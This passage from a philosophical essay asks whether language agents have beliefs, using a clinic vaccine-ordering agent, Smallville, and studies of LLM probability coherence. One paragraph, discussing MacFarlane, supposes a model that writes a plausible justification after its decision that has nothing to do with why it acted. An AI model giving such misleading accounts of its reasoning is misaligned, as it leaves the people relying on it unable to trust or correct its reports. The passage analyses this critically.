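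Schwitzgebel agrees with much of this but resists the anti-realist label. Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept of belief includes a mistake, because we apply it by looking at what people do and then assume that a stored inner state is causing them to do it. One piece of evidence is that we say people act because of what they believe. Schwitzgebel answers that "because" needn't introduce an inner cause, since a glass can break because it was fragile. Posłajko finds it simpler to suppose that the word works the same way in psychology as elsewhere. Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary concept includes both dispositions and inner causes, and that we may make it precise by keeping only the dispositions. Beliefs in that sense exist wherever the patterns of disposition do. He considers them real enough, even if, like fish, they are not a natural kind.

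Others think that Posłajko uses the wrong standard for what counts as real. Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, argues that Posłajko's way of separating the real from the unreal begs the question against dispositionalists. Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, argues that the reasons for saying that socially constructed beliefs exist are also reasons for calling them real. Posłajko has conceded part of Bantegnie's point. If general laws tied together the dispositions that make up a belief, he would place such beliefs halfway between the real and the unreal, but he sees little evidence of such laws.

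## Language agents and the disputed conditions on belief

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it is nearly possible to decide whether language agents, such as the clinic agent, have beliefs without first deciding which theory of belief is right. They go through the leading theories, starting with those that require the least internal structure in a believer, and conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on almost all of them.

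### The agents of Smallville

Their main example comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2023 built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with language agents. Each agent works like this:

1. It starts with a short text that describes its job, relationships and goals.
2. As it moves around the town, the software records what it observes as English sentences in a file called the memory stream.
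3. The stream soon grows long, so the language model scores the memories for importance and picks out those that are relevant now.
4. The model also draws general conclusions from the memories, for example about the agent's values, and adds them to the stream.
5. Each day the model writes a plan based on the agent's memories and goals. The plan goes into the stream too, and the agent revises it if something unexpected happens.

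One agent's starting text gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident of the town, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a declarative sentence with that content, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that...". In the clinic, the belief would be the entry about the twelve vials, and the desire would be the instruction to keep the clinic supplied. The table lists their verdicts.

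| Account of belief | Do language agents have beliefs? |
|---|---|
| Dispositionalism without feelings | Yes, because they tend to act in ways that would achieve their goals if their stored sentences were true |
| Interpretationism | Yes, because the goal of a party explains a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common |
| Dispositionalism with feelings | Only as borderline cases, if they feel nothing |
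| Representationalism | Yes, because the stored sentences represent the world and guide action |
| Putnam's machine states | Possibly |
| Lewis's common-sense roles | Yes, more or less directly |
| Psychofunctionalism | Possibly not, because they differ so much from us inside |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from Fodor to assess language agents under representationalism. Beliefs and desires must have contents that the world can match or fail to match, they must have causal powers, and the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. A sentence in the memory stream clearly meets the first two. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it also meets the third, because we can work out what the agent will do from what its file contains. They add that these agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that their language of thought is English.

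The table makes the case for belief in language agents look stronger than it is, because the four accounts that support it all describe the role of belief rather coarsely. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are also representationalists, but they take the details of the role from experiments on people, and by their standards the clinic agent's entry plays only part of that role. So the concession about psychofunctionalism also affects the verdict on representationalism. Someone who thinks that a believer must process information much as humans do can accept everything Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report about Smallville and still deny that its agents have beliefs.

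Their argument from Lewis's roles is also slightly incomplete. They point out that designers build these agents so that the stored sentences play the common-sense roles of beliefs and desires. But designs can fail, so we would still have to check that the agent uses the sentences in this way.

### A belief or a note

Suppose the nurse writes "twelve vials" on a slip of paper and puts it in her pocket. The slip isn't a belief, although reading it later may give her one. Perhaps the agent's entry is also just a note, and the agent believes something about the vials only while the model is reading it.

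One reason to think so is that the entry needs a reader who knows English. Fodor's inner sentences need no reader, because brain processes respond to their form. If someone inside the head had to understand them, that person would need beliefs about what they meant, and we would have to explain those beliefs too. The agent's file does have a reader, the model, which learned English in training and would understand the same sentence in a stranger's email.

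Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which suggests a reply. If the model is only one part of the agent, the file can be another, and the model reading the file is like the nurse recalling the count. Her memory of the count also has little effect until something brings it to mind.

How the agent uses the entry may matter more than where the entry is. When people find an old note of their own, they treat it as evidence. They may wonder when they wrote it, or which refrigerator they meant, before they make up their minds. They usually act on their beliefs without asking such questions. A language agent could do either. If it reads the entry and works out the order from it, the entry functions as a belief. If it first writes "My notes give twelve, but they're three days old, so I should ask the nurse", the entry functions as a note, and the agent forms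 its opinion after reading it. The same agent might treat one entry as a belief and another as a note.

The proposal also gives odd results about desires. "You desire that the party goes well" is a declarative sentence, so by the rule for belief, an agent with this sentence in its stream also believes that it desires a good party. It could then never want something without believing that it wanted it, or mistakenly believe that it wanted something, though people do both. The proposal also leaves out most of what the clinic agent seems to know. The agent acts as if vaccine must stay cold, but this isn't in its file, because the model learned it in training.

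Philosophers also dispute whether anything a model learns in training could be a belief. Grace Helton argues that you don't believe something if you can't change your mind about it. She reasons that believers ought to give up a belief when the evidence against it is strong, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. If the manufacturer changes the recommended storage temperature, the old figure will remain in the model's weights, which are fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation. They suggest that even if Helton's argument ruled out beliefs in the weights, it would still permit them in the activations, which change with the text. The agent's notes are better candidates for belief than either, because the agent can correct them, which it can't do with the weights, and because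 they last longer than the activations.

Goldstein co-wrote both this paper and the one on Smallville, but this one is more cautious about agents. It describes agents that write software by making a plan, testing the result and trying again when the plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether such agents have beliefs. It seems natural to say that an agent of this kind has beliefs about the state of its code, but a user sets its goals, and its training and various instructions influence its behaviour without any clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein also object that current agents begin each session with no memory of the last, which isn't true of the clinic agent. According to the textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), there is little evidence to settle the question, and the chapter can discuss the effects of memory, tools and action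 on a model's cognitive status only in theory.

### Cappelen and Dever's argument from observation

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, don't check language models against a list of theories. They begin with what anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that it is Paris. If you point out that it has named the wrong author for a book, it admits the mistake and corrects it. Cappelen and Dever then rely on links between these achievements and other states of mind. Applied to the clinic, part of their argument runs as follows:

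1. The agent reliably and correctly answers a variety of questions about the stock.
2. Anything that does this knows things about the stock.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.
4. So the agent has beliefs about the stock.

Cappelen and Dever draw further links from answering a question to performing an action, from actions to intentions, and from intentions to goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans", a claim they call the Whole Hog Thesis. They leave consciousness aside and say that they are not functionalists. Their argument requires only that we can reasonably rely on the links, as we do when we see someone act and infer that she intended to. The links need not be true by definition.

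Cappelen and Dever object to starting from the computations inside the model. People discover that other people have minds without examining anyone's neurons, and they see no reason to treat models differently. Many sceptics describe how a model works and then conclude that it is "just" that, for instance just autocomplete. This doesn't follow, any more than it follows that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. Likewise, a hundred-dollar bill is worth a hundred dollars even though it consists of dyed linen and cotton.

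A more careful sceptic might say that text prediction explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever ask whether "everything" includes understanding and answering questions. If it does, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands questions, and if it doesn't, she has assumed what she needed to prove. She could instead argue that prediction explains why the model *seems* to understand, without assuming that it doesn't. But she would still have to give that explanation, and saying that the model "just" predicts text doesn't provide one. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (2025), call such dismissals "Justaism" and complain that the people who make them don't specify which critical capacities the models lack.

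The weak point of Cappelen and Dever's own argument is the first premise, that the agent answers questions. A sceptic can agree that it produces the right words but deny that this is answering in the sense that implies knowledge. A speaking clock reliably gives the right time, and nobody thinks it knows the time. Cappelen and Dever can exclude the clock because it answers only one question, but Block's lookup-table machine answers many kinds of question. If observing behaviour is enough, the machine has knowledge, beliefs and intentions. If finding the table inside should change our minds, then inner workings matter. Cappelen and Dever allow strong contrary evidence to defeat the links, but they also hold that their conclusions don't depend on the details of ChatGPT's inner workings.

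The comparison with people doesn't remove this difficulty. A structuralist will say that our inference to a stranger's beliefs is supported by our knowledge that he is built much as we are. We have no such knowledge about a chatbot. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical views contain assumptions modelled on human beings. But it also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect such assumptions, which makes those judgements a less secure starting point.

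A sceptic who is sure that ChatGPT has no goals can also reason in the opposite direction, inferring that it has no intentions, so performs no actions, so doesn't really answer questions. Cappelen and Dever's argument therefore works only if we are more confident that ChatGPT answers questions than the sceptic is that it has no goals. The sceptic's starting point is harder to defend for the clinic agent, which handles orders as well as questions, than for a chatbot.

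### Contact with the world

According to the grounding objection, a model trained only on text can't have states that are about vials, because it has processed the word "vial" thousands of times but has never encountered a vial. In 1990 Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, asking how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with a thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus listens in and learns the patterns of their conversation well enough to imitate one of them. Then one islander invents a catapult and tells the other about it. The octopus has never seen a catapult or anything else on the islands, so Bender and Koller think it can't connect the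 new word to anything.

Goldstein and Levinstein give several replies. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing causes a model's activations, so the model is causally connected to cats, though by a long chain. A thing also doesn't have to cause its representation. A barometer can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a fall in air pressure causes both. A capable enough reader could also form hypotheses about what produced the text, as scientists do about particles they can't see. Finally, many current models process images as well as text, and some control robots. Goldstein and Levinstein mention one from Google that could pick out a bag of crisps from a counter when asked.

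They are undecided about the octopus itself. It has information about the catapult, since it can predict what the islanders will say about it. But the story leaves open whether the octopus also has internal states that stand for the catapult and influence those predictions. A later section sets out their conditions on representation and the evidence that models meet them.

The reply about long causal chains can't be enough by itself. A photocopy of an article about cats is also at the end of a causal chain that starts with cats, and photocopiers have no beliefs. The chain removes an obstacle to the model's states being about cats, but whether they are about cats must also depend on how the model uses them. The reply about images is useful in practice, since the clinic could install a camera in the refrigerator, but it won't satisfy everyone. Searle considered a robot with a camera in 1980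 and answered that the program would only receive more symbols.

In the clinic, both the count and the general concept of a vial need grounding. The count is easier to ground, because the doctor, like the agent, learns it from what someone tells her. But the doctor has handled vials, which helps her know what the message is about, while the agent has only descriptions of them. People can have beliefs about things they know only from descriptions, such as Antarctica or the Battle of Hastings, but they understand these descriptions partly through things they have seen, such as snow and horses. The objection is therefore strongest against a model that knows everything only from descriptions. It is much weaker against a model that can see or act, unless one agrees with Searle.

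### Belief as a way of giving reasons

The usual argument for attributing beliefs to the clinic agent is that they explain what it does. MacFarlane (2023) argues in *Belief: What is it Good for?* that the role of belief isn't to explain behaviour, even in humans, and that credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, explains it better.

In his example, Sam wants his lunch, which is on the far side of a ditch with a narrow board across it. He is 99 per cent confident that he can cross without falling. MacFarlane gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. Lunch is worth 1, going without lunch is worth −1, falling into a shallow ditch is worth −1, and falling into a deep chasm is worth −1,000. The expected utility of crossing is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, added together:

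- Over the shallow ditch: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98
- Over the chasm: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

Staying put is worth −1 in both cases, so Sam should cross the ditch but not the chasm. His desire for lunch and his belief that he would get across are the same in both, so they can't explain the difference, but his credence and utilities can. If his credence were 0.999, the expected utility of crossing the chasm would be about −0.001, and he should cross.

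MacFarlane argues that "belief" is more than a rough word for high credence, using a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Someone has stolen your phone, and the thief must be one of three people, a man and two women. Your only other evidence is that men commit 98 per cent of phone thefts. You may be very confident that the man did it, but it would be wrong to resent him, because you don't yet believe that he did. If you had noticed a bulge in his jacket and he wouldn't meet your eye, you might believe it and resent him, even with a lower credence. Beliefs and credences also differ in how they can be wrong. If four tossed coins all land heads, you were mistaken if you believed they wouldn't, but not if you were merely 94 per cent confident that they wouldn't.

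MacFarlane concludes that to believe something is, roughly, to treat it as a fact that could serve as a reason. He thinks we need reasons mainly because we have to act together. Nobody can convey all their degrees of confidence, or credences, to a colleague, but a hiring committee can agree to appoint someone because she is the most highly rated teacher. On his view, belief therefore makes sense only for creatures that exchange reasons. He would attribute credences but not beliefs to a dog, and he says the same of a solitary AI.

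The clinic agent can give its reasons to others. If the doctor asks why it hasn't ordered vaccine, it can answer that twelve vials remain and that they will last the week. MacFarlane contrasts this kind of exchange with his own experience of PayPal, whose software blocked his payment. The employee he phoned couldn't tell him why, because the system was opaque to the employee too. The software may have been very accurate, but without a reason he didn't know what to change.

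He also warns that programmers could add a second stage that produced a justification after the decision without affecting it. A language model might likewise write a plausible explanation unrelated to why it ordered nothing. The doctor can check for this to some extent by raising an objection, such as that four of the twelve vials have expired. If the agent accepts that this undermines its reason and orders more, the two have coordinated in the way MacFarlane describes, but they haven't if it gives a new excuse each time and never changes what it does. He can't require that the reason always come before the decision, since he cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think that people also reason largely to support opinions they already hold.

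Suppose the clinic's owners move the agent to a warehouse, where it reads shelf sensors and sends its orders to another machine, and nobody ever asks it for a reason again. It would be strange if it lost its beliefs in the move, just as a castaway doesn't lose hers on a desert island. MacFarlane could say that the agent keeps them because it can still give and accept reasons, but then an AI with this ability may have beliefs even when it is alone. His view that dogs lack beliefs remains hard to accept, because a dog that runs to the cupboard where the biscuits used to be seems to have a false belief, not merely a high credence. MacFarlane also disagrees with structuralists, since on his account animals whose brains resemble ours lack beliefs, while an agent whose machinery is unlike our brains may have them.

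Sam's two crossings also show a weakness in the agent. Its file contains the sentence that twelve vials remain, with no degree of confidence. A mistaken count would mean rescheduling an appointment in a quiet week, but during an outbreak it could kill someone. A sensible person would then count again, even though she was no less confident than before. An agent that stored only the sentence would need another basis for caution, such as a record of who counted and when, or an estimate that the model makes as it reads.

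### Two ways to explain belief away

Many sceptics try to explain why a model would appear to have beliefs even if it had none, without defending any theory of belief. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine two such arguments. They think that learning that a lifelong pen-pal was a machine would not by itself be a reason to deny that it had a mind. In their view, attributing a mind is the reasonable default, and the sceptic has to show why we should abandon it.

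The robustness strategy, as they call it, uses failures as evidence against an ability. A student who does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised answers. Similarly, if a model solves a problem but fails a slightly altered version, we should be less confident that it has the ability we credited it with.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning but think it rarely proves much, because a failure may have another cause. Models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in a few chunks rather than letter by letter, which is more like poor eyesight than poor thinking. People also make strange mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with a riddle about a surgeon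 who can't operate on a boy because he is her son. They still gave the usual answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, after someone had changed the story to make it wrong. Deciding which failures count is also hard, because it depends on how finely we describe the role of belief.

So the robustness strategy can reduce our confidence in a particular ability, but it doesn't show that models have no beliefs. If the clinic agent handled "twelve" correctly but ordered erratic amounts whenever the nurse wrote "a dozen", we should doubt that it kept track of the stock. If it went wrong only when she misspelled the vaccine's name, we should suspect a narrower fault.

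The etiological strategy appeals to how a model came to behave as it does. One version holds that because the model learned to predict text, prediction explains its words and we have no need to mention beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Often they don't compete. We can explain someone's raised arm by her nerve cells and also by her wish to ask a question. Predicting text can also require reasoning, as when the text is a syllogism and the next word is its conclusion. The explanation without beliefs isn't very informative either. "It predicted the next token" fits any output, so the doctor can't use it to work out whether the agent will order more if two vials break.

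They think this version works better against claims of conscious experience. Models learned from many human descriptions of feelings, which plausibly explains why they produce such descriptions, whether or not they feel anything. Learning from human text may also explain why the clinic agent writes that it is "quite sure" about the stock, but it hardly explains the agent's decisions about ordering.

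In the other version, a model's history or construction rules out mental states altogether. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that text from language models involves no communicative intent and no model of the reader's mind, partly because training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or when developers adjust it to suit people's preferences. Showing that it hasn't would require examining the model. They also think that claims about what a mind requires, such as a body, are too controversial to settle the matter. This reply puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, and a follower of Millikan would not accept it. She has a worked-out theory of why history matters, with independent support from biology, and answering her requires engaging with that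 theory.

Grzankowski and colleagues end with a position they call modest inflationism. On this view, we can attribute beliefs and desires to language models where an undemanding account of those states applies, but we should be much more cautious about consciousness. They call a state that meets Fodor's conditions an "F-belief". They concede that Fodor may have left out something important about human belief, but they hold that an F-belief would still be a real mental state of a leaner kind. A structuralist can accept that the clinic agent has F-beliefs about its vials but deny that these are beliefs, much as she can accept Schwitzgebel's belief*. She might add that anyone who calls F-beliefs mental has already sided with the functionalist.

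Some sceptics about language models could accept F-beliefs too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that the models have human-like understanding or "unified beliefs or intentions", but it allows words like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles, and an F-belief has such a role. For the agent's beliefs to be unified, what it writes about the vials must also fit with what it writes and does elsewhere, and only observing the agent can show whether it does.

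## Whether language models behave as if they had beliefs

If the clinic agent believes that twelve vials remain, its answers and decisions about the stock should be consistent with one another. Researchers have tested real models for this consistency, mostly with questions whose answers are uncertain, because a model's degree of belief should then have a measurable effect on what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder ask whether one hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicts a model's answers to many different prompts about the same case.

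Predicting a model's answers is not enough to attribute beliefs to it, since a pendulum is also predictable. Wilder adds in *do llms have beliefs* that any behaviour looks rational if we attribute strange enough beliefs and desires to whoever produced it. A single number meant to represent the model's degree of belief could encode all its answers if it had enough decimal places. Smolin and Wilder therefore decide in advance how the number may affect the answers. For example, a higher degree of belief that a patient is ill can make the model more likely to recommend a test, but never less likely.

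### Sixteen questions about each case

The experiment covers three subjects, with 500 cases in each:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a profile of a patient from an American health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads a transcript from the viewpoint of a player who isn't one. The unknown is whether a certain other player is.
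- **Social science experiments.** The model reads what people saw in two versions of a survey experiment. The unknown is whether the average response was higher in version A.

Each case comes with sixteen prompts. Three of them ask how likely the unknown is, and the model replies with a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen ask for a decision. One simply asks, for instance, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve use four thresholds, each worded in three ways. For a threshold of one third, the wordings amount to this:

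- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

The best decision is the same under all three wordings. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. The costs in the second wording give the same threshold.

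Smolin and Wilder use some of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on the hidden number. For a new case, they infer the number from the three answers about likelihood and use it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also infer it from the decisions and predict the answers about likelihood. They test nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

They report two measures of the predictions' success. The concordance index is the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the most capable models it was between 0.8 and 0.95. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for, and for the same models it was between 60 and 90 per cent. By both measures, the predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions followed the hidden number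 only loosely. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

The weaker models may look slightly better than they were, because Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases where a model gave a readable answer to all sixteen prompts. This excluded more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

### The formula and an example

For the prompts that set a threshold, Smolin and Wilder also fit a formula that uses the same two constants for every wording:

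logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Here *z* is the degree of belief and *τ* is the threshold. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The constant β measures how sharply the decision depends on whether the belief is above or below the threshold. The constant α is a general lean towards or against acting.

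Suppose the clinic tells its agent to order vaccine if the chance of running out this week is at least one third, which is odds of 1 to 2. If α is 0, the formula makes the odds of ordering equal to the ratio of the agent's odds to these threshold odds, raised to the power β. Let β be 4. If the agent's degree of belief is 0.5, its odds are 1 to 1, which is twice the threshold odds. The odds of ordering are then 2⁴, or 16 to 1, so the agent orders 94 per cent of the time. If its degree of belief is 0.25, its odds are 1 to 3, which is two thirds of the threshold odds. The odds of ordering are then (2/3)⁴, or about 0.2, so it orders 16 per cent of the time.

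| Degree of belief *z* | Chance of ordering if β = 4 | Chance of ordering if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 40% |

When β is 4, the doctor can usually predict what the agent will do from its degree of belief, and she can infer a good deal about that degree of belief from its orders. When β is 1, the agent orders 40 per cent of the time even though its belief is below the threshold, so she can infer little from one order. If β were 0, the supposed belief would make no difference to the agent's decisions, and there would be no point in mentioning it.

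An agent can also be coherent without following its instructions. If β stays at 4 but α is −2.77, the agent needs a degree of belief of 0.5, rather than one third, to be as likely to order as not. Its decisions still depend sharply on its belief, but its threshold is stricter than the one the clinic set.

Because α and β stay the same across wordings, Smolin and Wilder could fit the formula without one of the three wordings, one of the three subjects, or one of each, and then predict decisions for the kinds of prompt they had left out. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the decisions almost perfectly and had *R*² values of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than before. The accurate predictions are better evidence for belief than the main result, because a method that had only learned a model's habits with kidney patients would be little use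 for predicting its bets about werewolves.

### Stated probabilities and equivalent wordings

The easiest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it, and this works well for the best models. For these models, a single prompt asking for a numerical probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that Smolin and Wilder got by inferring the belief from all the other answers. For weak models, the stated number was a poorer guide.

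The three wordings of each threshold show whether a model also acts at the right level of confidence. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the thresholds it was given under all three wordings. Qwen3 32B did less well, and Gemma 3 4B did worse still. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under another wording. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a risk-averse agent might do the same.

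They suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. Such a model's answers rise and fall together from case to case, but it doesn't convert its confidence into numbers in the same way each time. Similarly, someone may reliably tell which of two rooms is warmer but guess temperatures badly.

### Branching the reasoning

Current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer. Because the software picks each token partly by chance, the same model can reason differently about the same patient on two occasions. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each subject:

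1. The model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about a case. The prompt did not ask it for a number.
2. From the end of each piece, the model answered a question about the probability five separate times.
3. Smolin and Wilder compared answers that followed the same reasoning with answers that followed different reasoning. They had 750 answers for each model and subject.

About half the variation in a model's answers about one case typically came from which piece of reasoning it had written. In a larger version, the researchers gave the model all sixteen prompts after each of twenty pieces of reasoning. Answers predicted other answers given after the same piece of reasoning better than they predicted answers given after a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin. But even across different pieces, the predictions were usually better than chance.

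So two copies of the clinic agent could receive the same messages, reason about them separately and end up with different degrees of confidence that the vaccine will last. They would probably still agree more than two unrelated models would, because they have the same weights. A later section discusses whether the believer is the model or each run of it.

### Probabilities that don't add up

Other researchers have tested models against the laws of probability, and many of their results are less favourable. One law is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the classical reason these laws matter, which is that anyone who breaks them is open to a sure loss. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.7 to the vaccine lasting the week and 0.5 to its running out. If it prices bets by these numbers, it will pay 70 pence for a ticket worth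 £1 if the vaccine lasts, and 50 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. It will then have spent £1.20 on tickets that pay £1 in total, whatever happens.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often break the laws of probability in ways that resemble human mistakes. GPT-4, which they tested, is now several generations old. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, studied how models respond to evidence. They gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They compared the second answer with the probability implied by the model's own estimates under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, was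 typically off by about 24 percentage points. For every model except GPT-4o, the first answers predicted the diagnosis better than the second.

The seven models also included Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. There is some evidence that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more coherently. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found this in models from five families that had been through only the first stage of training.

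In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven much more recent models followed the law of total probability. Suppose the agent in the clinic thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the nurse is careful. It thinks the probability that there are twelve vials is 0.95 if she is careful and 0.5 if she is careless. Its overall probability that there are twelve should then be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. If it says 0.7 when the doctor asks directly, its answers conflict. Potash gave the models similar problems and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. In some problems, the models had to judge how careful a source was from its past reports.

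OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed substantial conflicts that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The conflicts in Z.ai's GLM 5.3 mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Persistent conflicts make it harder to attribute beliefs to a model, because no single set of probabilities fits the model's answers, whatever the wording.

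More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 used thousands. In every model, larger conflicts were associated with less accurate answers.

A model can also obey one law and break another. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated two things together as more probable than one of them alone. But when the answers should have steadily risen or fallen as a quantity in the question increased, all three models' answers moved in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

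These findings conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they seem to. Pal and colleagues read the diabetes probabilities from a single token, T or F, which the model had to produce without reasoning, whereas Smolin and Wilder let the model reason first. *Beyond Calibration* points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer, since the probability of its first token need not match what it would write at length. Coherence also depends on whether the questions are asked together. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities from separate conversations often violate the laws of probability, but stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, where their earlier answers are part of the input.

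A degree of belief can also guide action well without obeying every law of probability. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that models made nearly perfect Bayesian updates when prompted to use evidence in some ways, but seemed to follow rules of thumb when prompted in others. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' assumptions about the world are inaccurate, so reasoning correctly from them doesn't help.

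### Saying one thing and doing another

Pal and colleagues also asked their models how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and then had them bet on the same events. The researchers gave each model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side its stated probability favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they hadn't merely misunderstood betting.

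*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed test of DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The models gave the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Suppose a model states a probability of 30 per cent for two patients but diagnoses only one. If the patients it diagnoses in such cases turn out to be ill more often than the others, it must have used information that its stated probability left out.

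All the models did this to some extent on all four medical tasks. But knowing the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, compared with 15 per cent for Llama-4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task, and clearly shifted in the wrong direction in only one. A model that did well here didn't always have coherent probabilities, which suggests that researchers should test the two separately.

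Some apparent mismatches between what a model concludes and what it does are measurement errors. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a program that searched a model's written reasoning for its conclusion and compared that conclusion with the model's action. The two seemed to differ in 26.4 per cent of cases for a Claude Haiku model. But the reasoning mentioned several options in passing, and the program often picked the wrong one. When the model had to label its decision, the rate fell to 0.7 per cent.

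Other mismatches look real. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way, then moved into it anyway. They also used probes, which the next section explains, to estimate where the model took itself to be. Its moves fitted this estimate better when it reasoned first than when it had to move at once, even though the estimate was less precise after reasoning. The model may therefore have had the information from the start but needed to reason to use it.

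### Inconsistent people

People are incoherent too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the finding by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people systematically violate the rules of rational choice, and compares human errors with similar ones by GPT-4. People sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error the Claude and Gemini models above avoided. *Beyond Calibration* cites a theory that predicts another human error. If the nurse gave separate probabilities for the vaccine running out today, running out later this week and lasting the week, they would probably add up to more than 1.

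Nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. If the nurse can be incoherent in this way and still have beliefs, then this kind of incoherence alone can't show that the agent has none. To treat them differently, one would need to show that the agent is much less coherent than the nurse, or incoherent in a way that matters more. The older models that bet against their own forecasts more often than not may be incoherent in one of these ways, but GPT-6.1 Sol hardly is, since its average gap on Potash's problems was 1.5 percentage points.

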